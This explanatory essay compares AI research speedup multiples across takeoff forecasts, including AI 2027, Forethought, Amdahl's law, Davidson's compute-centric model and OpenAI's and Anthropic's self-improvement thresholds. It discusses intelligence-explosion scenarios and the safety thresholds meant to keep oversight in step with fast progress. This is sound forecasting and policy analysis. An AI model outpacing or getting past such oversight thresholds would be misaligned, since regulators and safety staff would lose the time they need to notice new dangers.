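# What AI research speedups of 1.5x, 3x and 10x would mean in published takeoff models

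## What a research speedup measures

An AI research speedup is how many times faster some part of AI development goes with help from AI systems than without it. Forecasters usually write it as a multiple, such as 1.5x, 3x or 10x. It plays a large part in takeoff models, which forecast how quickly AI will improve once AI systems do much of the AI research. At each of these speedups, how close is AI to doing all the coding, to doing all the research, and to progress that speeds up further progress?

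Governments could use a speedup multiple as a warning threshold, since very fast progress leaves regulators and safety staff less time to notice new dangers. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the White House's National Security Memorandum on AI and the EU AI Act both treat AI that develops better AI as a key concern. OpenAI and Anthropic already include such figures in their safety policies. OpenAI's figure is progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, and Anthropic's is two years of progress in one year.

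A bare multiple settles little, because everything depends on what goes faster and on what the comparison is.

### Four things a multiple can apply to

Coding uplift is the speedup AI gives to programming work alone. It tends to be the largest and least informative speedup figure. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a technical supplement to the scenario AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) imagine AI that makes coding about 100 times faster, but they expect a far smaller speedup of research as a whole. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next, and faster coding does little to shorten those steps.

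Labour uplift is how many times more human researchers or engineers it would take to match the help AI gives. It measures research input, not output. Fortune (2026) quotes a figure close to this, reporting that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. This does not imply that research went 3.1 times as fast. A company that suddenly quadrupled its staff would not expect four times as many discoveries each month, because the new staff would wait for the same computers and repeat some of each other's work.

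Kokotajlo and Lifland's "AI R&D progress multiplier" applies only to software progress, meaning improvements in algorithms, data and training methods that yield more capable AI from the same computing power. It is the pace of software progress with AI help divided by the pace without it. They pose it to researchers as a question: how many weeks of work without any AI from after 2024 would match one week with it? If the answer is five, the multiplier is 5. The comparison assumes that computing power doesn't grow much in either case.

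Overall AI progress is software progress plus the gains from using more computing power. Modellers often track it through effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. People outside the AI companies notice overall progress when new models can do more.

The companies keep these apart. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with those counts, because research has many potential bottlenecks. OpenAI's November sequel, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), sorted the company's measurements into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs include lines of code changed, experiments, and a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale and is the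 only one of these three that bears directly on overall AI progress.

A speedup also depends on the baseline. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the pace of research with AI help to the pace it would have at the same moment without that help. Other forecasters compare the new pace with a past one, often that of the early 2020s. The two comparisons give different multipliers when ideas get harder to find. Suppose that human researchers working alone would now manage only half their former pace. AI help that doubles their pace then gives a multiplier of 2 under the first comparison but 1 under the second, because it only restores the former pace.

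### The milestones

Modellers attach their multiples to milestones, and the names sound more alike than the things are.

A superhuman coder (SC) is AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human, but far faster and in many copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify that the company could use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and that each agent would on average finish coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time the company's top coder needs. An SC need not have good ideas of its own, and in their main case elite human scientists still choose the experiments and direct large teams of agents. The AI Futures Model, which succeeded the AI 2027 forecast at the end of 2025, uses a weaker milestone, the automated coder (AC), which is AI that can replace a leading company's whole coding staff.

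A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher. Unlike a superhuman coder (SC), it must also have research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In AI 2027, the SAR must meet the same requirements as the SC for speed and number of copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that an SC would multiply the pace of software progress by 5 and a SAR by 25.

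Full research automation means that AI does all the work of AI research. The term doesn't specify how much work gets done, since a company could replace each researcher with one slightly better AI or with a million far better ones. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the non-profit research group Forethought, defines it as replacing each human researcher with 30 AIs, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times faster, which gives 900 times the cognitive labour. These AIs match the company's average researcher, not its best, so Forethought ranks them below AI 2027's SAR and probably nearer to its SC, which is not the order the milestones' names suggest.

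The last term, software intelligence explosion, means a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software ever faster without more computing power. It describes a process rather than a level of skill.

### From software progress to overall progress

Converting between software progress and overall progress requires knowing how much software and compute each contributed before AI began to help. Forethought assumes that they contributed half each to recent AI progress. The new overall pace is then the average of the software and compute paces, each measured as a multiple of its old pace.

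If compute keeps growing as before, a 1.5x speedup in software progress speeds up overall progress by 1.25x. A 3x software speedup gives 2x overall, and a 10x software speedup gives 5.5x. If compute is frozen, its half of the progress disappears, so a 3x overall speedup requires a 6x software speedup. This is why Forethought, whose simulations hold compute constant, equates three years of AI progress in one year with six years of software progress. With compute frozen, a 1.5x software speedup yields overall progress of only 0.75x, which is slower than before AI helped.

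The even split between software and compute is a simplifying assumption, and the results depend on it. If software progress became 3x as fast while compute kept growing, overall progress would be about 2.3x as fast if software had supplied two thirds of recent progress, and about 1.7x as fast if it had supplied one third.

These paces are rates of proportional growth, so they compound. If software normally becomes 3 times as efficient in a year, software progress at 3x achieves three years of gains in one, making software 27 times as efficient (3 × 3 × 3). Forethought starts from software that doubles in efficiency every three months. A doubling would take two months at 1.5x, one month at 3x, and about nine days at 10x.

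### The growth equation that most models share

AI 2027's forecast rests largely on judgements about how long humans would need to reach each milestone. Most other takeoff models use some version of an equation that economists developed for ordinary research, where steady progress has demanded ever more researchers. In the form that Forethought uses, with its symbols gathered together, it reads:

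pace of software progress = a × L^p × C^q × S^(−β)

L is research labour, C is experiment compute (the computing power that researchers use to test ideas), and S is the level that software has already reached. The constant a sets the scale. The labour exponent p measures how strongly the pace responds to more parallel labour, and q does the same for experiment compute. The pace rises with labour and compute. It falls as S grows, because researchers find the easy improvements first, and β sets how fast it falls.

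Two effects keep p below 1. People working in parallel duplicate and obstruct each other's work, and adding people without adding compute leaves fewer experiments per person. Forethought gives each effect its own symbol and multiplies them, but for most purposes only the product matters.

If AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to software, so when software becomes twice as good, the same computers supply twice as much research labour. Progress then speeds up if the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Whether it does depends on r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the equation, r equals p divided by β.

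Each time software doubles, further improvements become harder, and holding the pace steady takes 2^(1/r) times as much labour. The better software provides twice as much AI labour, so progress accelerates if and only if r is above 1. At r = 1, holding the pace takes twice the labour, so the pace stays constant. At r = 2, it takes only 1.41 times the labour, and the surplus speeds progress up. At r = 0.5, it takes four times the labour, so progress slows.

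How sharply progress accelerates also depends on the labour exponent, p. With r = 2 and p = 0.3, each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before. If software started at a 3x pace and was doubling monthly, it would need about 12 doublings, or a little over seven months, to reach a 10x pace. With r = 0.5 and the same p, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, so even a large initial speedup fades.

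When r is above 1, the equation implies that software becomes infinitely good in a finite time. Forethought avoids this by setting a ceiling on how good software can become and lowering r with every doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. The ceiling's value is one of the least certain numbers in the analysis.

A speedup multiple measures the pace of research at one moment, while r determines how that pace changes afterwards, and only once AI supplies the labour. While humans still do an essential part of the work, better software increases only part of the research effort, so the feedback is weaker than r alone would suggest. A 10x speedup is therefore possible with r below 1, and r may be well above 1 when a company is at 1.5x without yet having much effect on the pace.

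### How much labour each pace requires

The labour exponent, p, also relates labour uplift directly to software progress. If compute stays fixed, speeding up software progress by a given factor requires labour to grow by that factor raised to the power 1/p. The table shows the required labour growth for three exponents, and modellers' estimates of the exponent span at least this range.

| Pace of software progress | Labour needed at exponent 0.5 | At exponent 0.3 | At exponent 0.2 |
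|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 2.3 times | 3.9 times | 7.6 times |
| 3x | 9 times | 39 times | 243 times |
| 10x | 100 times | about 2,150 times | 100,000 times |

At an exponent of 0.3, a company needs about four times its present labour for a 1.5x speedup, ten times that for 3x, and about 55 times that again for 10x. The choice of exponent hardly matters in the 1.5x row, but in the 10x row it determines whether the required workforce is large or implausibly large. Much of the disagreement among takeoff models comes from this choice.

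The table can be applied to OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays. If an agent-workday were worth a full human workday, which is a generous assumption, total labour would be 4.1 times the human level, and with an exponent of 0.3 software progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. Forethought's 900-fold labour gives a speedup of 30x, 7.7x or 3.9x, depending on the exponent. Forethought's own median for the initial speedup of software progress is 8x, close to the 7.7x result.

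The table treats all extra labour as more workers of the same quality, but AI workers may also be faster or more talented. A researcher who thinks 30 times faster avoids the coordination problems that 29 additional colleagues would create, and a more talented one may find experiments that the others would never have tried. Either difference would raise the pace of research by more than the table shows.

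### Amdahl's law

The speedup can also be calculated from tasks instead of headcount. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that when one part of a computation is sped up, the remaining parts limit the overall gain. By the same law, if AI does a share f of research work in negligible time, only the share 1 − f still takes time, so the speedup is 1/(1 − f).

AI must automate a third of the work for a 1.5x speedup, two thirds for 3x, and nine tenths for 10x. The last few tasks to be automated add the most speedup. Going from 90% to 95% automation doubles the speedup from 10x to 20x, while going from nothing to 5% raises it from 1x to about 1.05x.

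If AI does a share f of the work s times faster, the overall speedup is 1/((1 − f) + f/s). This is why Kokotajlo and Lifland discount their 100x coding speedup so heavily. If coding takes up half the time in a research project, making it 100 times faster speeds up the whole project by just under 2x. Even making it a million times faster would not bring the project above 2x.

In the formula, f must be a share of the time the work took before automation. The share of code that AI writes is a poor substitute, because writing code may be a small part of the job. The time measured can be calendar time, which includes waiting for experiments, or only the hours that people work. If it is only hours worked, the formula gives a multiple of labour productivity, which must still be raised to the power of the labour exponent to give the research speedup.

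If AI takes over 90% of the working hours of a company's researchers, Amdahl's law implies that they become 10 times as productive. If this has the same effect as having 10 times as many researchers, a labour exponent of 0.3 means software progress runs at 2x. With compute growing as before, overall AI progress then runs at 1.5x. The company could truthfully report a speedup of 10x, 2x or 1.5x, depending on whether it measures researcher productivity, software progress or overall AI progress.

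Amdahl's law and the growth equation also give different results when one input becomes plentiful. Under Amdahl's law, the remaining tasks limit the speedup, so if humans still do a tenth of the work, it cannot exceed 10x. Forethought's equation has no such limit because it sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (the ease with which one can replace the other) at 1. Enough labour can therefore always make up for scarce compute, though at a worsening rate. Forethought flags this assumption as important. The growth equation is the better guide if AI researchers can get the same knowledge from fewer or smaller experiments, but Amdahl's law is closer to the truth if some experiments are indispensable.

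### The multiples in company safety frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This is a modest labour uplift. If each assistant counts as one more researcher, labour doubles, and software progress speeds up to between 1.15x and 1.4x for the exponents in the table. GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) is the first model OpenAI has released that meets this threshold, according to the company's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

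A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold either by being a superhuman research scientist or by causing a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months. Since a generation of models reflects both better software and more compute, the second condition is a 5x threshold on overall progress. With the even split between the two, meeting it requires software progress of 9x if compute keeps growing and 10x if it does not. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, because its oversight practices might no longer keep up with new risks.

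*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's wording defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months", and gives no way to tell when two steps between models are equivalent. It proposes instead limiting the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with 50% reliability, and having an independent body measure this. The objection is fair, because without a unit of progress nobody can tell when progress is five times faster. OpenAI may still change the wording, as it was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

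Anthropic has revised its own threshold twice in 2026, both times to clarify its meaning. The February version described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this as doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or as doubling researchers' productivity, and in April the company explained that it meant the former (Anthropic, 2026). The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes a worked example. Suppose that in a normal year compute triples and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so that effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate of progress, effective compute would grow about 81-fold in a year. If compute still contributes a factor of 3, algorithms have to contribute a factor of 27, which is three normal years of software progress, so Anthropic's 2x overall speedup requires a 3x speedup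 in software progress.

The July revision also changed the baseline. Progress must now run at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and also at twice the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must point to further acceleration. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It decided not to count the case in which AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays flat or falls, because whatever had offset the acceleration so far might continue to do so. An AI R&D progress multiplier of 3, or even 10, would therefore not meet the threshold by itself.

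## AI 2027: milestones built from judgement and researcher surveys

Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 takeoff forecast uses four milestones instead of a growth equation. For each gap between milestones, they estimate how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI and how much AI would speed them up. Both estimates come mostly from their own judgement, though small surveys of AI researchers inform some of the speedups. Every multiple in the forecast is an AI R&D progress multiplier, so it applies only to software progress.

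The forecast starts from a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027 and assumes that training compute doesn't grow afterwards. A companion piece, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when the SC will arrive.

Two milestones follow the SC and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best human researcher is twice as large, measured in doublings, as the lead of a company's best researcher over its median one. For example, if the best researcher's labour is worth 3 times the median researcher's, this AI's labour is worth 9 times the best researcher's. Superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

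| Milestone | Speedup of software progress | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% interval) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5x | 4 (1.5 to 10), but a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| SAR | 25x | 19 (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000x | none | April 2028 |

The median estimates for the three gaps add up to 118 years of human work, which AI would do in about 13 months. The 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

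The method estimates how long humans alone would take to get from one milestone to the next, then divides that time by the AI speedup. If humans would need three years and AI makes them 5 times as fast, the step takes 0.6 years. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says this is legitimate because both numbers describe research at the same stage, so the human-only estimate already includes the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

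### Where the human-only years come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first SC will already be a SAR, because people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard to automate. They divide the remaining 85% among three obstacles:

- The AI may only need new training environments that cost no more compute than the SC's did (25%). Human engineers could build these in about 2 years.
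- The new training may need much more compute, so that researchers must first find more efficient algorithms (30%). This would take about 5 years.
- The gap may be a scientific problem, such as how to learn from little data or how to train AI on research that nobody can easily grade (30%). This would also take about 5 years. For comparison, they note that game-playing AI took roughly a decade to get from AlphaGo to EfficientZero.

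A blend of these cases gives the 4 years in the table.

The 19-year estimate for the next gap, from a SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher, assumes that automating the company's median researcher takes 10 years of research at the 2025 rate, and that reaching a SAR takes 5 more. The step from median researcher to SAR therefore multiplies cumulative research by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The next step is twice as large as that one, so cumulative research must be multiplied by 1.5 twice more, to about 34 years, an increase of 19. If the step from median researcher to SAR took 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years.

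These assumptions also imply that r, the returns to software research, is about 4, far above the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a 50% increase in cumulative research to raise the progress multiplier about fivefold, which is 2.3 doublings of the multiplier for about 0.6 of a doubling of research. Tom Davidson, a researcher who builds takeoff models, put r at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute most of the difference to how much credit each side gives new abilities. Davidson mainly measures how much less compute newer algorithms need to match an old result, then doubles r to allow for new abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland think new abilities deserve more credit, since old algorithms might need an astronomical amount of compute to match them, or might never do so.

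None of the surveys asked about human-only years. Lifland told AXRP that these years are probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Doubling the human-only years doubles the forecast wait.

### How an SC came to be worth 5x

To estimate how much the superhuman coder's 100x coding speedup would accelerate software progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland list ways a company could use nearly unlimited coding labour to get more out of the same computers.

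The largest gain comes from concentrating compute on the most valuable project. If a company today gave its best team all of its compute instead of a fifth, that team might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With a superhuman coder (SC), the next experiment is ready almost at once, so the team might go 5 times as fast. AI 2027 guesses that this speeds up research as a whole by 1.5x to 3x. Researchers could also redesign projects around smaller experiments (1.2x to 2x), waste less compute by having the SC catch bugs beforehand and stop experiments once the result is clear (another 1.2x to 2x), and run experiments that test more variables at once (1.1x to 1.5x). But copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which human engineers with different backgrounds might not, so AI 2027 multiplies the speedup by 0.8 to 1 to account for the lost diversity.

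Multiplying the midpoints of these ranges gives 2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89, or about 5.8x. The 90% interval is 3.4x to 10x if the errors in the five guesses are independent. But most of the guesses depend on how well extra labour can make up for scarce experiment compute, so they could easily be wrong in the same direction, which would make the interval wider. The total would range from 1.9x with every factor at the bottom of its range to 18x with every factor at the top.

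Kokotajlo and Lifland then rounded down to 5x, which they call "just a guess". An SC might also build better training environments and help a little with choosing experiments, which would raise the figure, while unforeseen bottlenecks would lower it.

For the timelines forecast, Lifland estimated the same quantity at 8.5x, with an 80% interval of 2.5x to 40x, and Jurkovic estimated 5.5x, with an interval of 2x to 20x. Both intervals include 3x and 10x, so neither forecaster would be very surprised if the speedup in software progress was still below 3x, or already above 10x, when AI automated all coding.

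### Three routes to 25x

For the SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods, which gave 417x, 26x and 24x.

The forecasters got 417x by extending the list of factors they had used for the SC, multiplying its 5x by seven more. These included a gain of 2x to 8x in research taste from having so many AIs think about each decision, and another 1.5x to 5x from each AI having better taste. The 90% interval was 130x to 1,900x. They set this result aside because it felt too high.

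That was probably right, but it also casts doubt on the 5x, which they reached the same way. Interviews for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* provide some evidence of how far such lists overshoot. The researchers interviewed estimated an overall speedup directly and also estimated its parts separately. Their direct answers averaged about 5x (a geometric mean), but the parts multiplied together averaged 14x. If the list for the SC overshot in the same proportion, the 5.8x would fall to about 2x, and AI would automate coding before software progress reached 3x.

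The other two methods rely on surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter poll | 185 | Pace of your research with 10 times the compute | 1.2x to 2x |
| Slack poll | 6 AI safety researchers | Pace with 10 times the compute, and with a tenth of it | 1.18x and 0.6x |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's own survey, November 2024 to March 2025 | 8 current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Pace if everyone at the company were as good as the best, compared with everyone being as good as the median | 6.25x (3.25x from research taste alone) |
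| Interviews, March 2024 | 5 current or former staff of leading AI companies | Pace of overall AI progress with 30 copies of each person, thinking 30 times as fast | About 5x (range 1.5x to 20x) |

The 26x estimate starts with a company whose researchers all work 30 times faster on the same computers, so each has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. The Slack respondents thought that a tenth of the compute would slow them to 0.6 of their usual pace, but Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 because researchers at leading companies depend more on compute. Extrapolating to a thirtieth, they got 22% of the usual pace per hour of thought, which reduces the 30x speedup to about 7x. (Their formula gives 26%, or nearly 8x.) They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, and by about 0.5 for lost diversity.

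The 2.5 comes from the survey of eight, whose median answer was 6.25x. That figure compares a company of top researchers with one of median researchers, but real companies employ a mixture. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a real company is halfway between the two, so they took the square root of 6.25.

The result is very sensitive to the compute question. If they had used the Slack poll's median of 0.6 unchanged, the same steps would have given about 50x, and the poll's lowest answer, 0.2, would have given about 10x. The two of them also disagree about the 7x, which Lifland would raise to about 10x because AIs don't sleep.

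The 24x comes from the March 2024 interviews. The interviewees estimated a speedup of about 5x in overall AI progress, with compute growing as usual. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert it to software progress, then multiplied by 2.5 because the interviewees had imagined copies of all existing staff, whereas a SAR matches the best researcher. Without that last step, the interviews imply about 10x for software progress, close to Forethought's median of 8x for the same workforce. This suggests that a company gets roughly 10x by fully automating its existing staff, and that AI 2027's higher figure for a SAR depends on AI that matches the best of them.

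Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised by how closely the two survey methods agreed, and they settled on 25x. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods use the same figure of 2.5 from the same eight people and the 90% intervals are wide, at 8x to 139x and 5x to 112x.

The surveys are informal, and the eight respondents were friends of the forecasters. More respondents would be of limited help, since nobody has worked at a company with 900 times its present research labour. The surveys do show that people who run these experiments for a living expect compute to limit even a huge workforce. *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress*, a forum summary of the March 2024 interviews, lists this as its first takeaway. The answers are much too scattered to distinguish 10x from 50x.

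*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a later post from AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, argues by analogy. It describes an AI company whose researchers are far slower and weaker than today's. If that company would make much slower progress, the post argues, then a company with 200,000 AIs that each match the best human and run 50 times faster should see a comparable gain. The post estimates this gain at 10x or more, with a best guess of about 20x. The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks extra labour would hardly matter, but it relies on intuition and adds no new measurements.

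The two highest multipliers rest on less evidence. The 250x comes from squaring the 3.25x that the eight respondents attributed to research taste, because a superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above a SAR. This gives a further factor of about 10. For superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied by another 8, which they had reduced from a higher figure to allow for diminishing returns.

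### Where 1.5x, 3x and 10x fall

The simulation raises the multiplier exponentially as work on a gap proceeds, so each equal share of the work multiplies the pace by the same factor. Lifland and Jurkovic treat the period before the SC the same way. If AI gives no speedup at the start and an SC gives 5x, then 1.5x comes about a quarter of the way to the SC (ln 1.5 / ln 5 = 0.25) and 3x about two thirds of the way (0.68). The 10x mark comes 43% of the way from the SC to the SAR.

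The positions of 1.5x and 3x are probably too early, because Lifland and Jurkovic later found an error in their interpolation. With the method they intended and a starting point of 1.1x, a speedup of 1.5x comes 44% of the way to the SC, and 3x comes 81% of the way.

These are shares of the work, and the calendar runs differently because the pace keeps rising. If a gap takes humans H years, and the multiplier rises from a to b while AI crosses it, the wait in years is:

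H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

If humans alone would need 4 years to get from the SC to the SAR, and software progress speeds up from 5x to 25x over that gap, the gap lasts 0.40 years, or a little under five months. Software progress reaches 10x about three months after the SC, and the SAR arrives slightly less than two months after that. Kokotajlo and Lifland report a shorter median for this gap, 0.3 years, mainly because theirs includes a 15% chance of no gap at all. For the two later gaps, the formula gives 0.30 and 0.16 years, which match their medians.

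If the human-only time were 1.5 years, the low end of its 80% interval, 10x would come about five weeks after the SC. If it were 10 years, the high end, 10x would come seven and a half months after the SC, and the SAR would come a year after the SC. The true uncertainty is wider because the simulation fixes the multipliers at 5x and 25x in every run, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among its limitations.

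### The multiples in the scenario

The *AI 2027* scenario (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives dates for all three speedups. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose software progress runs at 1.5x in early 2026. At that stage, its AI solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but fails at even simple long tasks, and employees use it to automate the routine parts of their jobs.

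In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain reaches a 3x AI research speedup in January 2027 with a new model that is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments. The model's research taste matches only the 25th percentile of the company's scientists, so each researcher starts managing a team of AIs. OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder (SC) in March, when the speedup reaches 4x.

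By June the multiplier is 10x, and OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of software progress every month. Humans no longer write code, and most can't contribute anything useful, but the best still have some taste and planning ability that the AIs lack. If the company removed all its human researchers, research would slow by half. AI alone would therefore manage about 5x, so the scenario's 10x speedup still depends partly on humans.

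The multiplier reaches 25x in August and 50x in September, when 300,000 copies of a model better than any human researcher run at about 50 times human speed. It takes three months after SC to reach 10x and another two to reach 25x, as in the calculation above.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also convert some of these figures to speedups in overall AI progress. They halve the software multiple, so the 4x software speedup in March becomes roughly 2x and the 10x in June becomes about 5x. Halving leaves out the contribution of growing compute.

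A high multiplier may not last long. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a training cost that halves every year until AI suddenly raises the multiplier to 100x. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only 5 to 10 times before research reached the limits that human scientists would have reached years later.

The scenario's dates are toward the early end of what its authors expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and other team members had later medians. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that the steps they place in 2027 could happen about 5 times slower or faster.

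### The FutureSearch forecasts

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch, who expected slower progress. Four forecasters gave a median of 0.55 years from SC to SAR, with an interval from 0 to 2.1 years. If the multiplier still rose from 5x to 25x along the same path, 10x would come about four months after the SC instead of three. Three FutureSearch forecasters also expected the SC itself later, with a combined median of 2033, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

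The disagreement is larger for the gap between the SAR and the superintelligent AI researcher. Three FutureSearch forecasters, assuming a SAR in 2027, estimated that crossing this gap would take one year, while the simulation's median is 0.3 years. Yet they thought humans would need less time to cross it, 11.5 years instead of 19. Dividing the median human time by the median forecast time is crude, but it implies that software progress would average about 12x across this gap, compared with more than 60x in the simulation. On the FutureSearch figures, 10x is close to the typical pace after a SAR arrives, while the company in AI 2027 passes 10x before it has a SAR.

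## Models of the whole economy: Davidson's compute-centric model and GATE

AI 2027's takeoff forecast covers one company whose computing power stays fixed. Models of the whole economy add the chip industry and the money that pays for chips, so AI can speed up its own development through better hardware and economic growth as well as better software. Davidson (2023) built an early, detailed model of this kind at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and presented it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*.

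### How Davidson's model works

The model follows the effective compute in the world's largest training run. This is the product of three quantities: the efficiency of AI software, the computing that each dollar buys, and the dollars spent. The simulation repeats four steps:

1. Effective compute determines which cognitive tasks AI can do.
2. If there is also enough computing power to run the necessary copies, AI takes over those tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy.
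3. The extra research improves software and chips, and the extra economic output pays for larger training runs.
4. All of this raises effective compute, so AI can take over more tasks in the next round.

Davidson says AI can "readily" do a task if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. He weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks would add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

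Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them. He drew on several rough comparisons. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might close the gap, which would make it nearly 100,000-fold. Extrapolating the weak link between human brain size and IQ a very long way gives a gap of only about 100-fold. But that comparison ignores how uneven AI's abilities are, which widens the gap because a system can be superhuman at some tasks long before it can manage others. Davidson considers anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible.

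The model also assumes that the world "wakes up" once AI can do about 6% of tasks. Investment then rises steeply, and human effort in software research grows by about 25% a year.

### From 20% to 100% of tasks

Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate 100%. Across 10,000 simulations with different assumptions, the median is 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. For the tasks in software and hardware research alone, the median is 4.3 years. The research period is longer because AI research is probably easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive work, it may already do much more than 20% of AI research, so the economy-wide period starts when progress is already fast.

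These measure what AI could do, and companies might take longer to use it. Davidson's own medians, which allow for such delays and for sudden jumps that the model cannot represent, were 3 years for the economy and 5 years for AI research.

In Davidson's best-guess run, crossing the gap takes about 5 years with AI's contributions to research and the economy, and about 12 years without them. Effective compute therefore grows about 2.4 times as fast on average. This speedup in overall AI progress is much smaller at the start of the period and much larger at the end.

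### How much automation each speedup requires

One benefit of automating part of the research is that people can move to the work that AI can't yet do. If AI automates a share f of the tasks, this gives the gain from Amdahl's law, 1/(1 − f).

The second gain is that companies can run far more AIs than the number of people they replaced. The automated tasks therefore get done much more thoroughly, which partly makes up for the shortage of human work on the rest. Davidson's best guess about how far this can go implies an upper limit of 1/(1 − f)³. Automating half the tasks would then multiply research work by between 2 and 8, depending on how many AIs are running. The range is about 1.25 to 2 at 20% automation and 4 to 64 at 75%.

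Research work is still only an input. To allow for duplicated effort, Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the full technical account, suggests an exponent of roughly two thirds. Eight times the work would then give four times the progress. (The labour exponent of 0.3 used earlier is lower because it also reflects the shortage of experiment compute, which Davidson's model handles separately.)

In a forum post with nearly the same title as his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson also guesses the speedups directly: about 1.3 times for AI research with 20% of its cognitive tasks automated, and about 1.8 times with 40%. Both guesses lie very close to the curve 1/(1 − f)^1.16. The table extends that curve to higher speedups and compares it with the range from the two limits after applying the two-thirds exponent.

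| Speedup of AI research | Tasks automated, on the curve through Davidson's guesses | Range implied by his limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 30% | 18% to 46% |
| 3x | 61% | 42% to 81% |
| 10x | 86% | 68% to 97% |

The 1.5x row is the most reliable, since it lies between two numbers that Davidson gave. The 10x row is an extrapolation, and the true share may be nearer the bottom of its range, because Davidson expects companies to run very large numbers of AIs by then. The speedups apply to chip design as well as software, so they aren't quite the same quantity as AI 2027's AI R&D progress multiplier. They also describe the immediate effect of automation. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so progress would slow again unless automation kept increasing.

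Even so, all three speedups arrive before AI can do all the research, as they do in AI 2027.

The model has no milestone for coding. If coding made up half of AI research by value, automating all of it would give a speedup of about 2.2x on the curve, and between 1.6x and 4x under the two limits. That is less than the 5x that Kokotajlo and Lifland assign to a superhuman coder (SC), perhaps partly because they define an SC as also being far faster than the people it replaces.

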